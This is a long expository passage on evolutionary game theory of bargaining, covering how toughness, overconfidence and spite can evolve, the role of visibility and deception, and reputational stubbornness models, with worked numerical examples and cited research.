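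An unbiased player already makes the best choice for himself, so he loses almost nothing by departing from it slightly. But his opponent chose her action to suit herself, so even a slight change in it can help him. Mathematicians call the loss second-order and the gain first-order.

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2004), in *What to Maximize if You Must*, turned this argument into a general theorem that covers biases of any kind, such as overconfidence, altruism or concern for status. In almost every game, and for almost every kind of bias, a player facing unbiased opponents would earn more with some small positive or negative bias than with none. A population in which the more successful types spread therefore can't settle at zero bias. The exceptions, such as a game in which the opponent's reaction happens to make no difference to the player, would disappear if the payoffs changed slightly.

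The theorem has several conditions:

- The players choose from a continuous range of actions, and their payoffs vary smoothly with those actions.
- The game has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises and nobody's action is at the limit of what is possible.
- No other equilibrium lies arbitrarily close to that one.
- The players know each other's preferences, although the result also holds in an example where they observe them with some random error.

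These conditions exclude the Nash demand game, where a player's payoff drops suddenly to zero once the demands exceed the pie. They also exclude Heifetz and Segev's traders, because games with private information usually have a continuum of equilibria, and the effect of a small bias could depend on which one the players move to. Heifetz and Segev get round this by assuming that the mechanism works the same way when the traders become biased. The reasoning behind the theorem also explains their result, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

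The theorem also doesn't imply that toughness in particular will evolve. In an example from the same paper, two players each choose how much effort to make, and each can overestimate the return on their own effort. With one of the constants set to 1, a player who makes effort *x* while the other makes effort *y* earns (1 − *by* − *x*)*x*. Overconfidence evolves whether *b* is positive or negative, but its consequences are very different in the two cases.

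If *b* is 1/2, the players resemble rival firms, each of which lowers the other's price by producing more. An overconfident firm produces more, and its rival cuts back. But when both firms have the bias that evolution favours, each earns 0.155, compared with 0.160 if neither is biased. If *b* is −1/2, the players resemble partners who benefit from each other's work. An overconfident partner works harder, which makes it worthwhile for the other to work harder too, and each earns 0.463 instead of 0.444. The theorem therefore explains why some bias should survive, but the direction of the bias and its effect on the players' payoffs depend on the game.

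Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel point out that the same result applies to delegation. In almost every game of this kind, a player can gain by hiring a representative whose preferences differ from their own. For instance, an owner selling a house might gain by sending an agent who is visibly less keen to sell than the owner is.

### Changing the rules of bargaining

If toughness spreads because tough bargainers do better, a change in the rules should eventually change how tough people are. Heifetz, Segev and Talley argue that policymakers who treat people's biases as fixed may therefore misjudge the effects of their reforms. They use the sealed-bid auction to examine three kinds of intervention.

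A government might pay traders for reaching a deal. If the traders had no biases, a payment of 1/6 to each would be ideal. It would offset their tendency to shade their bids, so they would trade whenever the value exceeded the cost. The joint gain would rise from 0.141 to 0.167, assuming the traders fund the scheme through a tax they pay whether they trade or not. But a subsidy also makes each deal more valuable, so there is more to win by holding out. Once the traders' biases have adjusted, rising from 0.1 to 1/6, the government has to pay each trader 1/3, twice as much, to achieve the same result.

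Alternatively, the rules might forbid deals with only small gains. Heifetz, Segev and Talley suggest that some existing laws work roughly like this, including cooling-off periods and the refusal of courts to enforce very one-sided contracts. If traders could deal only when their stated valuations differed by at least 1/2, toughness would no longer be an advantage and the biases would disappear. But the chance of a trade would fall from 18 to 12.5 per cent, and the joint gain from 0.108 to 0.083, so the traders would be worse off overall. They would nevertheless feel better off while bargaining, because their biases had made the earlier gain seem like only 0.072.

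Shared ownership reduces the bias. Suppose two partners jointly own an asset and want to separate. Each bids for the whole asset, and the higher bidder buys the other's share at the average of the two bids. If one partner owns everything, this is the same as the ordinary auction, and both have a bias of 0.1. If one owns a quarter, the bias falls to about 0.024. If each owns half, the bias is zero, and the asset always goes to the partner who values it more. A partner who might either buy or sell doesn't benefit from a bias in one direction, because a bias that helps a seller hurts a buyer.

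### Toughness between states

The same trade-off appears in a model of war. In *A Bargaining Theory of Conflict with Evolutionary Preferences* (2017), Little and Zeitzoff start from a standard model in which two sides either divide something peacefully or fight over it. They let each side's attitude to fighting differ from the material consequences of fighting, and assume that those who do better materially reproduce more. Irrational toughness brings better bargains but also more wasteful conflict.

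To see how this bias can help, imagine two countries that dispute a territory worth 1. Each has an even chance of winning a war but would suffer damage worth 0.2, so each can expect 0.3 from fighting and should accept any peaceful share above that. If the leaders of one country feel that the damage to them would be only 0.1, they will hold out for 0.4. The other country would still rather give them 0.4 than fight, so they gain 0.1 without a war. But if the other country doesn't know exactly what they will accept, it is in the same position as the seller naming a price, because a smaller offer keeps more of the territory but risks a war that both would regret.

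Little and Zeitzoff conclude that the biases that evolve in their model inevitably lead to conflict. Selection among states seems a weak basis for this, since states are few and rarely disappear. The model is more convincing as an account of attitudes that people acquired in smaller disputes and now bring to international ones. Konrad and Morath (2015) do treat countries as the competitors, and also find that selection makes them reject peaceful divisions they would otherwise accept, but in their model this happens because there are few rivals.

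### Evidence from human bargainers

Heifetz and Segev cite two well-known findings as signs that people become tougher when they have to make a stand against somebody else. One is the endowment effect, the tendency to ask more for something one owns than one would pay to get it. An owner who overrates what she is selling behaves like the biased seller in the model. The other is the self-serving bias in negotiations, where each party sincerely thinks that a fair settlement would favour them.

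This resemblance is only weak evidence, because the endowment effect has other possible explanations. People may dislike losing things more than they like gaining them, whether or not this helps them bargain. The endowment effect also concerns owners, while the model predicts that buyers will be as biased as sellers when they share the gains equally.

A better test would be whether the bias varies with the setting as the model implies. Heifetz, Segev and Talley define a person's true valuation as the price at which they would trade in a market where they couldn't influence the price. The bias should therefore be absent in such a market and appear when people haggle. It should also shrink when people own something jointly, and grow when a third party subsidises agreement. Heifetz and colleagues note that laboratory biases vary a great deal with the setting, but their analysis is theoretical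 and doesn't test these predictions.

Researchers have done much more work on whether tough bargaining gets results. *Being tough or being nice?* (Hüffmeier, Freund and colleagues, 2014) combined 34 studies of negotiations in which one side's gain was the other's loss. Hard bargainers did better economically, while soft bargaining led to better relations and feelings. The studies compared strategies rather than biases, and someone can bargain hard while knowing exactly what a deal is worth. But the results support the assumption that opponents concede more to a tough bargainer.

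Hard bargaining worked best when the negotiators could see each other and when they knew the range of deals that both sides could accept. The advantage of seeing each other fits the idea that toughness helps when opponents can perceive it, though it could have other causes. Hüffmeier and colleagues had expected soft bargaining to do better when a failure to agree was likely and costly, but it didn't. This is less surprising given the subsidy example, where making agreement more valuable also increased the reward for holding out.

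According to HKUST (2022), researchers who posed as iPhone buyers on Craigslist got larger discounts when they wrote in a tough, firm style. In a laboratory negotiation over an antique sugar bowl, warm and friendly buyers paid 15 per cent more on average.

A newer meta-analysis, *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025), combined 90 studies with about 16,000 participants. Negotiators who opened with ambitious offers got much better deals than those who opened with moderate ones, by 1.14 standard deviations. They also failed to reach a deal more often, by 0.42 standard deviations, and left their counterparts less satisfied. There is much less evidence on failed negotiations, with 13 measured effects compared with 187 for the value of deals.

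The figure of 1.14 counts only negotiations that ended in a deal, so it can't show whether ambitious offers raise a bargainer's payoff overall. In the earlier example, the buyer's average gain from a completed purchase is 0.25 with no bias, 0.5 with a bias of 1/3 and 0.75 with a bias of 2/3. The toughest buyer gains the most per purchase, but he buys so rarely that his overall payoff is the same as that of a buyer with no bias.

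In the model, the seller lowers her price because she recognises that the buyer is hard to please. Ambitious offers may succeed for a different reason. In two further experiments by Petrowsky and colleagues, they worked mainly by drawing the recipient's attention to facts that made the proposed price seem reasonable.

People don't always respond to toughness as calmly as she does, either. In *A Deep Dive Into Distributive Concession Making and the Likelihood of Impasses*, Mertes, Kunz and Hüffmeier (2023) had participants negotiate with a collaborator of the researchers who followed a set pattern of concessions. Small concessions made a breakdown more likely, mainly because they left the participants with less rather than because they broke the norm of returning a favour. The participants also became angry and began to doubt that the other person wanted a deal, which helps to explain why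 the talks failed. In Heifetz and Segev's model, a tough trader loses only the deals that the biases rule out, and opponents never walk away in anger. Mertes and colleagues add that breakdowns are probably rarer in laboratory studies than in real negotiations, partly because some studies penalise participants who fail to agree. The most profitable degree of toughness may therefore be lower in practice than either the model or the laboratory results suggest.

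## Spiteful preferences that make opponents give way

Unlike Heifetz and Segev's tough traders, a spiteful player may judge correctly what a deal is worth, but wants the other side to lose. Economists often write such a preference as

utility = own material payoff + α × rival's material payoff

A player with an α of zero is selfish, one with a positive α is altruistic, and one with a negative α is spiteful. With α = −1/2, for example, a player would give up 0.4 to make a rival lose 1. Since selection acts only on material payoffs, a spiteful preference should die out unless it changes what the rival does.

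### A rival who produces less

Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost. If they produce *x* and *y*, the price is 1 − *x* − *y*, so the first firm earns *x*(1 − *x* − *y*). Each owner knows the other's preferences. A selfish owner does best by producing (1 − *y*)/2, so two selfish owners each produce 1/3 and earn 0.111.

If the first owner instead has an α of −1, she cares only about the difference between her profit and her rival's, which is (*x* − *y*)(1 − *x* − *y*) = *x* − *x*² − *y* + *y*². Her best output is therefore 1/2, whatever her rival does. He is selfish and knows her preferences, so he produces only 1/4. She earns 0.125, an eighth more than before, and his profit falls from 0.111 to 0.063.

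If he had kept producing 1/3, she would have earned only 0.083. Her whole gain comes from his producing less, even though she doesn't choose her output to make him do so.

### Substitutes and complements

The two firms' outputs are strategic substitutes, which means that when one firm increases its output, the other gains by reducing its own. Each extra unit that one firm sells lowers the price, which makes it less worthwhile for the other to produce. With strategic complements, an increase by one side makes an increase more worthwhile for the other. Prices are often strategic complements. If one of two competing shops raises its prices, some of its customers go to the other shop, which can then gain by raising its own.

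Spite is useful when actions are strategic substitutes for the opponent, and altruism is useful when they are strategic complements. This holds whether the actions are harmful or helpful. Cleaning a shared kitchen benefits both housemates, but the more one cleans, the less the other needs to. A housemate known to be spiteful cleans less, so the other cleans more. An arms build-up harms the other side, but it may give that side more reason to arm. In that case, a country with visible goodwill towards its neighbour builds fewer weapons, and the neighbour gains by building fewer too.

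### The exchange over altruism and spite

In *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, Bester and Güth (1998) set out to explain how altruism could survive selection. In their model, a player who chooses *x* against an opponent who chooses *y* earns *x*(*m* + *ky* − *x*), where *m* is a positive constant and *k* lies between −1 and 1. Each player's action benefits the other if *k* is positive, making the actions strategic complements, and harms the other if *k* is negative, making them strategic substitutes.

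Bester and Güth found that a moderate degree of altruism is the only stable preference when *k* is positive, and that selfishness is the only one when *k* is negative. But according to *選好ベースの進化ゲーム*, 鵜野's Japanese-language review of their paper, they considered only players who give the other's payoff a weight, α, between zero and the weight they give their own, so nobody in the model could be spiteful. When *k* was negative, selection pushed α down to zero, the lowest value available. This showed that selfishness beats altruism in such games, but not that it beats spite.

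Two papers lifted the restriction in 2000. One was by Alex Possajennikov, and the other was Bolle (2000), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable? And envy and malevolence?* Both found that spite can be stable when the players' actions harm each other, as DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, report. They give Possajennikov's formula for the only stable preference as

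α = *k*/(2 − *k*)

For positive *k*, this is the degree of altruism that Bester and Güth found. For negative *k*, it is negative, so the selfish outcome in the original model resulted from leaving out spite.

### Why selection stops at −1/3

For the two firms, *m* = 1 and *k* = −1, so the formula gives α = −1/3. The condition that no newcomer can do better than the existing players gives the same value.

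Suppose that everyone in the population has the same α. An owner with this preference who faces an output of *x* does best by producing

*y* = (1 − (1 + α)*x*)/2

A newcomer with a different preference will produce a different amount, and the opponent will respond according to this rule. The newcomer's profit, *x*(1 − *x* − *y*), then becomes

(*x* − (1 − α)*x*²)/2

which is highest when *x* = 1/(2(1 − α)). The population can resist every newcomer only if its members already produce this amount when they meet each other. Setting *x* equal to *y* in the response rule shows that they produce 1/(3 + α). The two amounts are equal when 3 + α = 2 − 2α, which gives α = −1/3.

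At this value, each firm produces 3/8, the price is 1/4, and each owner earns 0.094. The table shows the material payoff of the owner on the left.

| Own preference | Opponent is selfish | Opponent has α = −1/3 | Opponent has α = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.111 | 0.090 | 0.063 |
| α = −1/3 | 0.120 | 0.094 | 0.056 |
| α = −1 | 0.125 | 0.083 | 0 |

In a selfish population, an owner with α = −1 earns more than an owner with any other preference, so strong spite can invade. But when two such owners meet, they produce so much that the price falls to zero. A selfish owner does best against an opponent with α = −1, because that opponent produces 1/2 whatever her rival does. Selection therefore favours some spite among selfish owners but reduces it when it is extreme.

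The owners would each earn 0.125 if they both produced 1/4. Two selfish owners each earn a ninth less than this, and two owners with the stable degree of spite each earn a quarter less. Only the owners lose, since buyers benefit from the lower price. In other settings, too, players rarely gain from being spiteful together. *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* (2012) shows that if everyone in a group becomes more altruistic towards the others, the group's total material payoff can't fall, as long as the equilibrium is stable.

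Spite also makes an owner less willing to give way. When the other firm produces one more unit, a selfish owner cuts output by half a unit, while an owner with α = −1/3 cuts it by only a third. An owner with α = −1 doesn't cut it at all, and one with α below −1 raises it. Possajennikov (1999), in *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences*, points out that whether players face strategic substitutes or complements therefore depends on evolved preferences as well as material payoffs.

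### A case where mild altruism is stable

Suppose instead that two shops sell different products and compete on price. Each shop's sales are 1 minus its own price plus half the other shop's price. If one shop charges *x* and the other charges *y*, the first earns *x*(1 − *x* + *y*/2), so *k* is 1/2 and the stable α is 1/3.

| Own preference | Opponent is selfish | Opponent has α = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
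| Selfish | 0.444 | 0.465 |
| α = 1/3 | 0.446 | 0.469 |

An altruistic shopkeeper charges more than the price that would earn her the most if her rival's price stayed the same, because her higher price sends him customers. He responds by raising his own price, which sends some of them back. If he is selfish, he earns 0.465 and she earns 0.446, while a selfish shopkeeper in her place would earn 0.444. In a large population, her type spreads even though she earns less than her rival, because most selfish shopkeepers meet each other and earn less than she does.

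Two shopkeepers who are altruistic towards each other both charge 0.75, while two selfish ones charge 0.67, so the altruists' customers pay more. The altruists still don't reach the best outcome for themselves, which would be to charge 1 and earn 0.5 each.

### Making a threat to walk away believable

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton explain in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* how spite can help a bargainer. If the parties fail to agree, both usually lose, but for a spiteful bargainer, the other side's loss partly makes up for her own. Others therefore believe that she will accept a breakdown if necessary, and they give in to demands they would otherwise resist.

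The spiteful responder described earlier, who held out for a third of the pie in the ultimatum game, had α = −1/2. He would hold out for a quarter if α were −1/3 and for half if it were −1.

Spite can help in the same way when a breakdown leaves both sides with something. In the earlier example of two countries disputing a territory worth 1, each could expect 0.3 from a war. Suppose the leaders of one country have an α of −1/3. They value a war at 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, and a peaceful share of 0.4, which leaves 0.6 for the other country, at 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. So they hold out for 0.4, just like the leaders in that example who underestimated the damage from a war. An observer of the negotiations couldn't tell the two kinds of leader apart, but only the spiteful ones would give up some of their own payoff to harm the other country when there was nothing to negotiate about.

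If both countries have such leaders, neither gains an advantage. They can still agree on any division that gives each of them between 0.4 and 0.6. If both sides know each other's preferences and care less about the other's losses than about their own gains, there is always a peaceful division that both prefer to a wasteful war. The risk of war is greater when they are unsure what the other will accept. Macé and colleagues point out that spite then makes risking a conflict more attractive, because conflict seems less harmful and victory more rewarding.

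Spite can be more destructive when there is nothing to divide. In Clifton's version of Chicken, where a crash is ten times as bad for a driver as swerving alone, a driver who knows the other won't swerve prefers to crash only if her α is below about −0.82. A selfish opponent who recognises this will swerve, but two drivers like her will crash. The stable degree of spite in the two-firm example would be too weak to change the choice of a driver who knew the other wouldn't swerve.

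### Opponents who don't respond

A spiteful player gains nothing from her spite if her opponent doesn't respond to it. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore add players who always take the same action, whatever their opponent's preferences. Suppose all the owners in the earlier example always produce 1/3. A newcomer with α = −1 produces 1/2, but her opponents don't cut their output, so she earns 0.083 while everyone else earns 0.111.

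DiGiovanni and colleagues show that a population of this kind is neutrally stable, as is one in which everyone responds to their opponent and has the stable degree of spite. Neither is evolutionarily stable. Selfish owners who do respond can enter the first population, because they also produce 1/3 and earn 0.111. If enough of them arrive by chance, spite becomes profitable again. Ellingsen's fair population had the same weakness, since responsive players could become common in it without changing any of the bargains.

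Working out the best response to each opponent may also take time and effort. DiGiovanni and colleagues find that if it takes even a little, only players with a fixed action are stable. But a fixed action suits only one game, so a player who faces many games needs a separate rule for each. Applying a single preference to all of them may take less effort.

DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated small populations that played two games, one of which could have a negative *k* and the other a positive one. When each rule was costly enough, the players usually came to share a single preference, which was spiteful or altruistic depending on the games. When *k* was −0.5 in half the encounters and 0.5 in the rest, the players became somewhat altruistic. When nine-tenths of the encounters had the negative *k*, their combined payoffs were close to the lowest in that set of simulations. In most of these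 experiments, though, the researchers set the cost of a rule just high enough to produce this kind of result, and they acknowledge that it might seem unrealistically large. The simulations therefore show that spite could evolve this way, but not that it is likely to.

Another objection is that the model allows too few preferences. Suppose some newcomers among the spiteful owners produce 3/8 against the existing players, as everyone else does, but only 1/4 when they recognise each other. They earn 0.094 against existing players and 0.125 against each other, so they spread. Game theorists call this a secret handshake. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (Tu and Juang, 2018) shows that when players can have any preference and can see each other's preferences, an outcome is stable only if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. Earlier work had reached a similar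 conclusion for a single population. The inefficient spite in Possajennikov's model would therefore be unstable if players could have any preference.

DiGiovanni and colleagues reply that a secret handshake requires more complicated behaviour, which should also carry a fitness penalty. They show that, with this penalty, a player who uses a secret handshake can't invade a population whose members always take the selfish equilibrium action. They only conjecture that the penalty would protect spiteful populations that play several games. The case for stable spite is therefore strongest when players can recognise a general attitude in their opponents but can't easily coordinate with others of their own type.

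### Favouritism within groups and spite between them

Possajennikov found that if players can't see each other's preferences, only selfishness is stable. But Konrad and Morath (2011), in *Evolutionarily Stable In-group Favoritism and Out-group Spite in Intergroup Conflict*, describe a conflict in which hidden spite can evolve. Their players never give way to spite, because each assumes that everyone else shares their preferences. Spite still benefits them because selection in a small population favours players who do better than the others.

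In the model, two groups of *n* players compete for a prize. Each player chooses how much effort to contribute and bears the full cost of it. A group's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, and every member of the winning group receives *Q*. Selfish players would each contribute *Q*/(4*n*), but the evolutionarily stable amount is higher:

*Q*/(2(2*n* − 1))

Extra effort by one player improves that player's relative position by reducing the expected winnings of *n* rivals, but worsens it by increasing the expected winnings of *n* − 1 teammates, who have made no extra effort. The first effect is slightly larger because the player always has one more rival than teammates.

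With two players in each group and a prize of 1 for each winner, each player's contribution rises from 0.125 to 0.167. Both groups try equally hard, so each still has an even chance of winning. The extra effort only lowers the average payoff, from 0.375 to 0.333.

Konrad and Morath then ask which preferences would lead players to contribute the stable amount. Let *a* be the weight that a player gives to each teammate's payoff, and let *s* be the weight given to each rival's loss. The stable combinations are those for which

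(*n* − 1)*a* + *ns* = 1/(2*n* − 1)

In groups of two, a player could have an *a* of 1/3 and no spite, an *s* of 1/6 and no altruism, or something in between, such as an *a* of 1/6 and an *s* of 1/12. Affection for teammates and hostility to rivals both make people fight harder, so a player with more of one needs less of the other to make the same effort. Selection therefore doesn't favour any of these combinations over the others. The model explains why people might fight harder than their own interests justify, but it doesn't predict that they will hate their rivals.

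This explanation holds even if teammates are unrelated and the players form new groups before every conflict. It differs from a model by Eaton, Eswaran and Oxoby (2011), in which players can see each other's preferences and choose both how much to produce and how much to take from others. In that model, altruism towards one's own group and spite towards outsiders develop through separate activities, and both depend on how opponents react.

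Konrad and Morath's formula also implies that both attitudes weaken quickly as groups grow. In groups of five, altruism alone would need a weight of only about 0.028, and spite alone about 0.022. Konrad and Morath suggest that researchers could test this. If the prediction is right, their model may help explain rivalry between small bands but can't account for strong hostility between groups as large as nations.

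## When toughness is hidden, faked or only suspected

The buyer who undervalued the deal gained from his bias because the seller saw it and lowered her price. If she can't see it, she charges 1/2, the best price against an unbiased buyer. A buyer with a bias of *t* then buys only when his true value is at least 1/2 + *t*, and his true expected payoff is

1/8 − *t*²/2

Every bias now loses him money. An unbiased buyer earns 0.125. A bias of 0.1 reduces this to 0.120, and a bias of 1/3, which was the most profitable when the seller could see it, reduces it to 0.069.

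### How visible toughness has to be

Sellers who can't observe an individual buyer's bias may still know what buyers are like in general. Suppose every buyer has a bias of 1/3, and sellers have learned from experience to charge 1/3. The buyers earn 0.167 each, more than they would if they were all unbiased. But an unbiased newcomer pays the same low price without missing any worthwhile purchases, so he earns 0.222. Because each buyer does better by being unbiased while the others stay tough, unbiased buyers spread, and sellers raise their prices again.

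Between these extremes, suppose the seller sees the buyer's bias with probability *q* and otherwise charges whatever suits the average buyer. The most profitable bias is then

*t* = *q*/(4 − *q*)

If she always sees the bias, this gives the familiar 1/3. If she sees it half the time, the best bias is 1/7, and if she sees it one time in ten, it is about 0.026. So some toughness is still favoured when the bias is only sometimes seen, but the less often it is seen, the smaller the best bias. *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (2007) gives a general method for finding which preferences survive, and shows that the method can be adapted to imperfect observation in other games.

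Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, studied how the outcome depends on whether two randomly matched players can see each other's preferences, which may be of any kind. A stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium in material payoffs if they can't, and efficient if they can. For outcomes in which nobody randomises, both conclusions still hold after small changes in how much the players can see.

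Hiding preferences therefore removes the advantage of commitment, but bargaining can still be wasteful. For example, Skyrms's even mixture of demands for 1/3 and 2/3 corresponds to a Nash equilibrium but wastes a third of the pie.

The efficiency result for visible preferences seems to conflict with Heifetz and Segev's model, where traders are visibly tough and lose deals because of it, but the two models allow different newcomers. In Heifetz and Segev's model, newcomers can differ only in how tough they are, and each is equally tough with everyone. In the model of Dekel and colleagues, newcomers can also use the secret handshake that threatened the spiteful owners, so they can invade any inefficient population.

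*On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour* finds that tough behaviour survives in a two-stage Nash demand game, where almost all the surplus may be wasted. In the ultimatum game, it dies out unless the proposer directly observes the responder's commitment. The games differ in how much a player can find out before acting. Two stages can give players something to react to, whereas an ultimatum proposer makes her only offer before the responder has done anything.

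The replicator dynamic can still preserve tough responders while every offer is generous. But if proposers can't tell which responders are tough, those responders lose money when they reject an occasional low offer and get no better treatment afterwards.

### Pretending to be committed

If opponents give way to players who seem committed, a flexible player has a reason to fake commitment. A buyer could act like someone with a bias of 1/3 until the seller names her price, then buy whenever the item is worth more to him than that price. He would pay 1/3 and earn 0.222, the same as the unbiased newcomer among tough buyers. If enough buyers did this, sellers would stop taking apparent toughness seriously.

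Robson and Samuelson, whom Heller and Mohlin quote, object to the common reply that feelings show in people's faces. They argue that such signals are themselves products of evolution. Animals mimic one another, and some people succeed by misleading others about their intentions. A complete model would have to explain both the signals and the preferences.

In Heller and Mohlin's *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (2019), each player has a preference and a level of cognitive sophistication, and higher levels carry a larger fitness penalty. When two players of different levels meet, the more sophisticated one has some chance of deceiving the other. A successful deceiver sees the victim's preferences and can make the victim believe whatever she wants about how she will play. If the deception fails, or if the players have the same level, they see each other's preferences and play a Nash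 equilibrium based on them.

Heller and Mohlin find that in almost all games, only efficient outcomes can be stable, even when deception takes little effort and always works on less sophisticated players. If the most sophisticated players reached an inefficient outcome when they met each other, equally sophisticated newcomers could use a secret handshake to recognise one another and do better.

In games where players can punish an opponent, the efficient outcome is stable only if the effective cost of deception exceeds the most a player could gain by being the only one to depart from it. To find this effective cost, Heller and Mohlin divide the cost of each level of sophistication by the probability that a player at that level deceives the least sophisticated players, then take the lowest ratio.

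The sealed-bid auction from Heifetz, Segev and Talley illustrates the condition. Suppose each trader chooses whether to bargain with no bias or with a bias of 0.1. It is efficient for both to have no bias, but a trader who switches to the bias gains about 0.0037. If the least costly way to deceive others costs 0.001 and works one time in five, the effective cost of deception is 0.005, and the efficient outcome is stable. If it works half the time, the effective cost falls to 0.002 and the efficient outcome is unstable. No other outcome can be stable, so the population never settles.

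These results depend on the assumption that equally sophisticated players see each other's preferences perfectly. Heller and Mohlin acknowledge that this assumption seems mild but matters a lot, and they examine weaker versions of it. They also treat deceiving others and detecting deception as a single skill, so their model doesn't cover someone who fakes commitment well but is easily fooled.

### Holding out against a possible bluff

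Pretending to be stubborn can also work when everyone knows that people pretend, provided a few people really are stubborn. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) study two players who divide a pie and lose from every delay. Each player has a small chance of being stubborn and is otherwise rational. A stubborn player always demands the same share, accepts that share or more, and rejects anything less.

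A rational player can make the same demand as a stubborn one. But if he later proposes a compromise, he reveals that he isn't stubborn, because a stubborn player never would. Abreu and Gul show that when the players can make offers frequently, the first to reveal this concedes the opponent's demand almost at once. In effect, each player can only hold out or concede completely, a situation game theorists call a war of attrition.

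Suppose two players each demand 0.6 of a pie, and each day of delay reduces its value to them by 1 per cent. A player who concedes gets 0.4. If he waits another day, he loses 1 per cent of that 0.4, or 0.004, but gains 0.2 if the other player concedes during the day. Waiting and conceding are therefore equally good for him if the other player has a 2 per cent chance of conceding that day.

In equilibrium, each player concedes at this rate. If one were more likely to concede, the other would always wait, and if one were less likely to, the other would concede immediately. In general, when player *i* demands *a*ᵢ, player *j* demands *a*ⱼ and *j*'s discount rate is *r*ⱼ, player *i* concedes at the rate

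*r*ⱼ(1 − *a*ᵢ) / (*a*ᵢ + *a*ⱼ − 1)

Every day without a concession makes it more likely that the other player is stubborn. If each starts with a 5 per cent chance of being stubborn, this rises to about 14 per cent after 50 days and 37 per cent after 100. After 150 days, any rational player would have conceded, so two players who are still holding out are both stubborn and will never reach a deal.

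A rational player in this conflict earns 0.4 on average, the same as if he conceded on the first day, because the chance of getting 0.6 only offsets what he loses by waiting. Two rational players would each do better by splitting the pie equally at the start, but neither could propose that without revealing that he would give way.

### Who gives in first

The two players in this example make equal demands and are equally likely to be stubborn, so neither has an advantage. Abreu and Gul show that if one player is in a weaker position, that player must sometimes concede at the start.

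Suppose Ann demands 0.5 and Ben demands 0.8, and each has a 1 per cent chance of being stubborn. Ben can get 0.5 by conceding, so he loses 0.005 for each day he waits. Ann can get only 0.2 by conceding, so she loses 0.002 a day. Either would gain 0.3 if the other conceded. Ann must therefore concede at a rate of about 1.7 per cent a day to keep Ben willing to wait, while Ben needs to concede at only about 0.7 per cent a day to keep Ann willing.

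Because a rational Ann would concede faster, her holding out is stronger evidence that she is stubborn. At these rates, Ben would be certain of it after 276 days, but Ann would need 691 days to become certain about him. This can't be an equilibrium, because a rational Ben would concede at once after 276 days, and Ann, expecting this, would stop conceding shortly beforehand. The two must become certain at the same time, which is possible only if there is a 94 per cent chance that Ben concedes at the start. If he doesn't concede then, Ann immediately considers him much more likely to be stubborn.

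The table shows what a rational player earns with each demand, if every demand carries a 1 per cent chance that the person making it is stubborn.

| Own demand | Opponent demands 0.5 | Opponent demands 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Demanding 0.8 never does better than demanding half. An opponent who wants half can wait, and an opponent who also wants 0.8 is in no hurry to accept the remaining 0.2. In Ellingsen's model, responsive players recognised stubborn ones and gave way however much they demanded. Here a greedy player has to convince others that he is stubborn, which takes longer the more he demands.

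A player is also stronger if he is more likely to be stubborn or if his opponent is more impatient. Abreu and Gul show that if each side can imitate any of a wide range of stubborn types, delay and waste disappear as the chance of real stubbornness becomes very small. The players then divide the pie in inverse proportion to their discount rates. If the pie loses 1 per cent of its value a day for one player and 2 per cent for the other, the more patient player gets 2/3. If they are equally patient, each gets half.

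The order of offers doesn't affect this result, as long as both players can make them often. But the range of types matters. When both players could imitate only someone who demanded 0.6, making stubbornness rarer didn't reduce the waste, because rational players held out longer before conceding.

### Why anyone is stubborn in the first place

Abreu and Gul take the stubborn players as given, but Abreu and Sethi (2003), in *Evolutionary stability in a reputational model of bargaining*, try to explain them by evolution. In their model, rational players incur a penalty for behaving in a more sophisticated way than stubborn players. The working-paper version adds that this penalty may be arbitrarily small.

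A purely rational population is unstable if working out what to do reduces each player's payoff. If equally patient rational players split every pie of size 1 evenly but each loses 0.01 this way, each keeps 0.49, while a newcomer who always demands half gets 0.5.

The cost can also allow greedier types to survive. Suppose there are only three types: stubborn players who demand 0.6, modest players who demand 0.4, and rational players who lose 0.01 in every bargain and imitate the stubborn ones. Two modest players who meet get 0.5 each.

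Modest players can enter because conflict is so wasteful. A rational player who faces a demand of 0.6 earns 0.4 on average, minus the cost, while a modest player accepts 0.4 and bears no such cost. Stubborn players can also enter, because while they are rare they do almost as well as the rational players who imitate them. They do worse only when they meet another stubborn player, and even then the difference is small, because a rational player eventually concedes and gets 0.4 of a pie that has lost much of its value.

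The three types each earn 0.41 when about 10 per cent of the population is modest, 8 per cent is stubborn and 82 per cent is rational. If the modest or stubborn type becomes more common, it earns less than the others and declines.

If playing rationally reduces a player's payoff by only 0.001, the equilibrium shifts to about 1 per cent modest, 2 per cent stubborn and 97 per cent rational, and everyone earns 0.401. Nearly all the greedy demands then come from players who would eventually give way. The few stubborn players are enough to give these demands some credibility, and they remain in the population because they avoid that small reduction in payoff.

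This balance depends on there being no fourth type. Someone who always demanded half would earn about 0.46 if everyone recognised that he would never give way, so his type would spread. But if rational players mistook him for another rational player and waited for him to concede, he would get nothing from them and earn less than 0.06 overall.

Once nearly everyone always demands half, no other type can enter. A rational newcomer incurs the cost and gains nothing. This makes a fair population safer than in Ellingsen's model, where responsive players could become common by chance because they earned as much as fair ones.

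### Stubborn players who choose their demands

Abreu and Gul's precise predictions depend on stubborn players not choosing their demands. Sanktjohanser (2022), in *Optimally Stubborn*, lets them choose their first demand but changes nothing else, so they still can't concede once bargaining has begun. With this change, a rational player's equilibrium payoff can be anything feasible when stubbornness is rare, and delays can be any length.

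This is because a player's demand can now affect whether others believe the player is stubborn. Ann had the advantage over Ben partly because their demands were equally credible. Suppose instead that people think someone who demands 0.8 has a 10 per cent chance of being stubborn, while someone who demands half has only a 0.1 per cent chance. Ann is now the weaker player and must concede immediately 68 per cent of the time. Such beliefs can be self-sustaining, because they determine which demands rational and stubborn players find worth making.

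Sanktjohanser illustrates the difference with a political leader who makes a public demand in an international dispute. The leader knows whether voters at home would punish a retreat, but foreign governments don't. A leader who would face such punishment can take that into account when choosing what to demand. Abreu and Gul's assumption fits an employee whose manager has set the demand and given her no power to negotiate.

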